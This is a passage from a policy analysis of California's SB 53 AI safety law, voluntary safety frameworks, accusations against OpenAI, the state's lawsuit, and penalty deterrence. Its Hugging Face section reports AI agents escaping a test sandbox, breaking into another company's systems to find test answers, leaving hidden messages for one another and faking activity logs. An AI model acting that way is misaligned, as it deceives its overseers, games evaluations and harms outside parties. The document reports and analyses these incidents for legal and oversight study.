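Supporters of the laws can also answer that a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is true of promises in the compliance document, but if the voluntary policies fall outside the act, a company can delete a promise from one of them without telling the state or giving a reason. Anthropic explained its February revision in detail, though under its own policy.

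Finally, critics can object to a vague framework. How much this deters a company depends on whether the criticism hurts it. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the institute's reviewers criticized the change and urged the company to reverse it. They still gave Anthropic a C+, the same overall grade as in the previous edition and the highest of the nine companies they assessed. A developer may not lose much by promising less if its rivals are equally weak.

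### Whether deception law reaches the voluntary promises

A company that leaves a promise out of its compliance framework can still be liable for lying about it, because SB 53's ban on false statements also covers voluntary documents such as Anthropic's risk reports. General consumer law may reach further. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has sued many companies for breaking privacy policies that no law required them to write. California also has broad laws against false advertising and unfair competition, and in 2002 its Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit under them against Nike over its public statements, including press releases and letters, about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether it had misled anyone. An AI developer's statements about its safety practices are similar,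 since customers may choose a product partly because they trust its maker.

Like SB 53's ban, these laws are hard to apply to a sincere promise that a company later abandons openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Fine print does not necessarily correct a false impression, so the state could argue that the original promise was misleading because the exception was in a footnote. But the state would have to show that the impression was likely to matter to customers, and many of them have never heard of these policies.

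The prospect of such a lawsuit gives companies another reason to write cautiously. In its current policy, Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments" and repeatedly says it cannot make guarantees. Even if Anthropic missed all of those goals, a plaintiff would struggle to show that the company had promised to meet them.

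## Alleged breaches since the first law took effect, and who acted on them

An SB 53 penalty falls only on the company that breaks its framework, which avoids the main weakness of a legislative threat. How well it deters companies depends partly on whether California enforces it. In the law's first eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating it, and the state does not appear to have acted publicly on either accusation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but both claims in the suit rested on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

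### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI considers a model capable enough to facilitate significant harm through hacking. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires safeguards meant to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

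OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In the safety report it published with the model, it said they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing its tests and the findings of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

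Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also doubted OpenAI's factual claim, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

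If the state sued, the court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which would be difficult because OpenAI cannot measure it reliably. If the court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse breaking the framework, though the court could take that belief into account and set a low penalty.

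OpenAI could have avoided most of this risk by rewriting the sentence first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the release appears to have followed in the ten months since. The state could be investigating privately or could have concluded that OpenAI complied, so other developers can't tell from its silence how it would interpret an unclear promise.

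In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its models, including the risk of losing control of them, and had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the February dispute, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document. But the state would still have to show that SB 53 covered the commitment, and since May OpenAI has had two frameworks, only one of which it designated for California.

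Outsiders could make both accusations without help from an inspector or an employee because OpenAI had published its frameworks and reported on its models. This suggests that publication helps watchdogs find possible breaches, but only those that show up in a company's public documents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 became public because the victim noticed it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents, which are models carrying out tasks without step-by-step human direction, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part,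 and Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and 13.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, but within a week of it. That was faster than the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident, and the disclosure was public, whereas a report to the state would have been confidential.

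Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee at a hearing on August 10 that OpenAI had not been required to report the hack, which he said "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

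Three of the law's four categories of incident plainly did not apply, because nobody had been killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and whether it applied is less clear. In late August, after the hearing, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer.

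SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED reports that this expressly covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe as the act defines one. The attack on Hugging Face does not obviously show that, so Snow's conclusion is defensible.

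Snow was speaking about the duty to report. Whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework is a separate question for the Attorney General.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, complained at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark was about the lack of evidence, which is partly due to the law's confidential reporting and lack of audits. She did not accuse any company of violating the law.

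The closest thing to an audit was a review by METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI set its limits. The company let them examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. The Illinois law will give auditors much wider access, but not until 2028.

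Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill would at least have required an outside auditor. Nobody can know whether the auditor would have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July.

### No amendment in 2026

The California legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI asked for a stricter law on August 21, ten days before the deadline for passing ordinary bills that year. Governor Newsom's office answered criticism of the law by saying it "was designed to be updated". A newly elected legislature convenes on December 7, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by January 1.

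The incident did not quickly produce a new law, even though it was highly publicized and the company responsible was asking for one. This is weak evidence about whether a single failure can do so, because lawmakers had less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and may still act in 2027. A prosecutor, however, had responded within four months of the attack.

### California's suit against OpenAI

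Several states responded to the hack using existing laws. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of a group of states. The letter demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

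California went furthest. Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, makes two claims:

- OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.
- OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a condition that interferes with rights the public shares.

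The state brings neither claim under SB 53, and the caption, which lists the laws it is suing under, does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still support the case, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could also bring an SB 53 claim later, since that act preserves remedies under other laws.

The deception claim concerns assurances much like those in a safety framework. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The public assurances described how OpenAI was already testing its models, so the state avoids the difficulty of applying deception law to a promise about the future.

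The state also says that agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a wiki, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

California alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly reported at least 54 of them, though some may have been minor. Rijo notes that Attorney General Bonta's press release refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders.

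OpenAI did not necessarily break a law by leaving incidents out, since the state had said that even the Hugging Face hack was not reportable. The omissions matter more to the deception claim, because a company that reassures the public about its testing may mislead people if it leaves out most of the failures.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as alleging that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

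California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It also wants the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance, make OpenAI give up money it gained unlawfully, and impose requirements on how it tests and monitors its models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He said the company takes the problem seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

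Pusateri's objection has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If California sued one company for something that happens at all of them, the others would learn little about which conduct to avoid. But the state's case is also about what OpenAI told the public, how it responded to warning signs and what it withheld from investigators, which each company controls even if it can't fully control its models.

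The suit may affect how much companies disclose. OpenAI gave the state the figure of 80, and the state put it in a public complaint. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to share such counts, or not to count at all. But withholding information is also risky, because Bonta condemns OpenAI for doing so and is also suing over misleading reassurances.

Also in November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no penalties. The nonprofits argue that none of the developers can reliably control its models and that all of them must be stopped. If they won, the burden would fall on careful and careless developers alike, so as a deterrent it would resemble a new law more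 than a fine.

### How the older laws compare with SB 53

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The company did not follow its framework, or broke another duty in the act | The practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | The conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares |
| Does the company need to have made a promise? | Yes, for a claim that it broke its framework | No, though misleading assurances can support a claim | No |
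| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and return of unlawful gains | The cost of ending the nuisance |
| Can a court order changes? | Not under the penalty clause | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue? | Attorney General | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Mainly government lawyers |
| Public action against a frontier developer over safety testing by early December 2026 | Apparently none | Yes | Yes |

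SB 53 is the better tool against a plain broken promise, because the state only has to prove the breach. Under the older laws, California will have to persuade a court that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people or that its testing put the public in unreasonable danger, and OpenAI can dispute both claims at length.

The older laws are better suited to the Hugging Face hack because they apply to harm far below SB 53's definition of a catastrophe and allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Bonta may have chosen them for either reason, or because OpenAI's compliance framework contains few specific promises for the state to enforce.

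It is unclear which law carries the larger penalty, because that depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI would owe at most $400,000. If it counted all 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, each defendant would owe at most $44 million.

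Courts have accepted very high violation counts in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations, a count based on the trial judge's estimate of how many misleading communications the company sent out. Counting OpenAI's public assurances in a similar way could produce a penalty hundreds of times larger than SB 53's maximum for one violation. OpenAI would presumably reply that few people chose its products because of what it said about internal testing.

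Bonta filed suit about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for this kind of case, but OpenAI may not have to pay anything for years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled six years later. A group of Californian local governments began a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled it for $305 million in 2019. By comparison, SB 53 took effect about nine months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, so penalizing one company is not always faster than passing a new law for all of them.

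Some consequences come quickly. OpenAI has had to answer subpoenas, pay lawyers and defend itself in the press. A court can also impose temporary restrictions before a trial, and a settlement could come much sooner than a judgment.

### The calculation with a direct penalty

The threat of a shared law could outweigh the gain from a breach only if that breach made the law sufficiently more likely. With a direct penalty, the condition becomes

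g < p × F / (1 + r)^T

where g and r are still the gain from the breach and the yearly discount rate, and:

- p is the probability that the state discovers the breach, acts on it and makes the company pay
- F is what the company would then pay
- T is the number of years until it pays.

A developer now faces the penalty if it breaks its own promises and avoids it if it keeps them, regardless of how many other companies there are or how they behave.

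The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a company saves $5 million by breaking a promise, discounts the future at 20% a year and pays after two years. The probabilities are invented.

| Penalty | Amount | Probability | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared law, from the earlier example | $50 million | 5 points higher because of the breach | $1.7 million |
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 10% | $0.07 million |
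| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 100% | $0.7 million |
| Skipping a test and lying about it, once all three state laws apply | $10 million | 10% | $0.7 million |
| The same | $10 million | 100% | $6.9 million |
| A 30-day violation under the proposed FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 10% | $2.1 million |
| A very large penalty under the Unfair Competition Law | $300 million | 10% | $20.8 million |

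With these numbers, one SB 53 penalty deters less than the shared law did, even if the company is certain to pay it. SB 53 solves the free-rider problem, but its penalty is too small. If the state catches and penalizes one breach in ten, the fine would have to be at least $72 million to outweigh a $5 million gain made two years before the fine. Under the existing cap, California could reach that amount only by proving 72 violations.

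The fine may be enough for promises that cost little to keep. Suppose a company would save $50,000 in staff time by not publishing a risk assessment. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty in two years is worth about $69,000 today, so the company should publish. Outsiders can also easily spot a missing document, which raises p. The Midas Project alleged this kind of breach in September.

Nobody can estimate p from the record so far. There have been two public accusations and no known penalties. That is too little evidence to show that the state will not enforce the law, particularly since it will not discuss its investigations. Developers can also lower p themselves by wording a promise vaguely or deleting it before they act against it.

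A very large penalty under the Unfair Competition Law could outweigh the $5 million gain even if it were unlikely and slow. If only one skipped test in ten leads to an incident that outsiders notice, and the state wins half of the resulting cases, p is 5%. A $300 million penalty paid after six years would then be worth about $5.0 million when the company made its decision, almost exactly what it would save by skipping the test. With a smaller penalty or a weaker case on deception, skipping the test would be more profitable.

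A court order could raise the cost further. California is asking for requirements on how OpenAI tests its models, and a developer racing its rivals may fear delay more than a fine. Suppose there were a 5% chance that, within two years, an order would delay a new model long enough to cost the company $200 million. The expected loss would be $10 million, which outweighs a gain of about $6.9 million.
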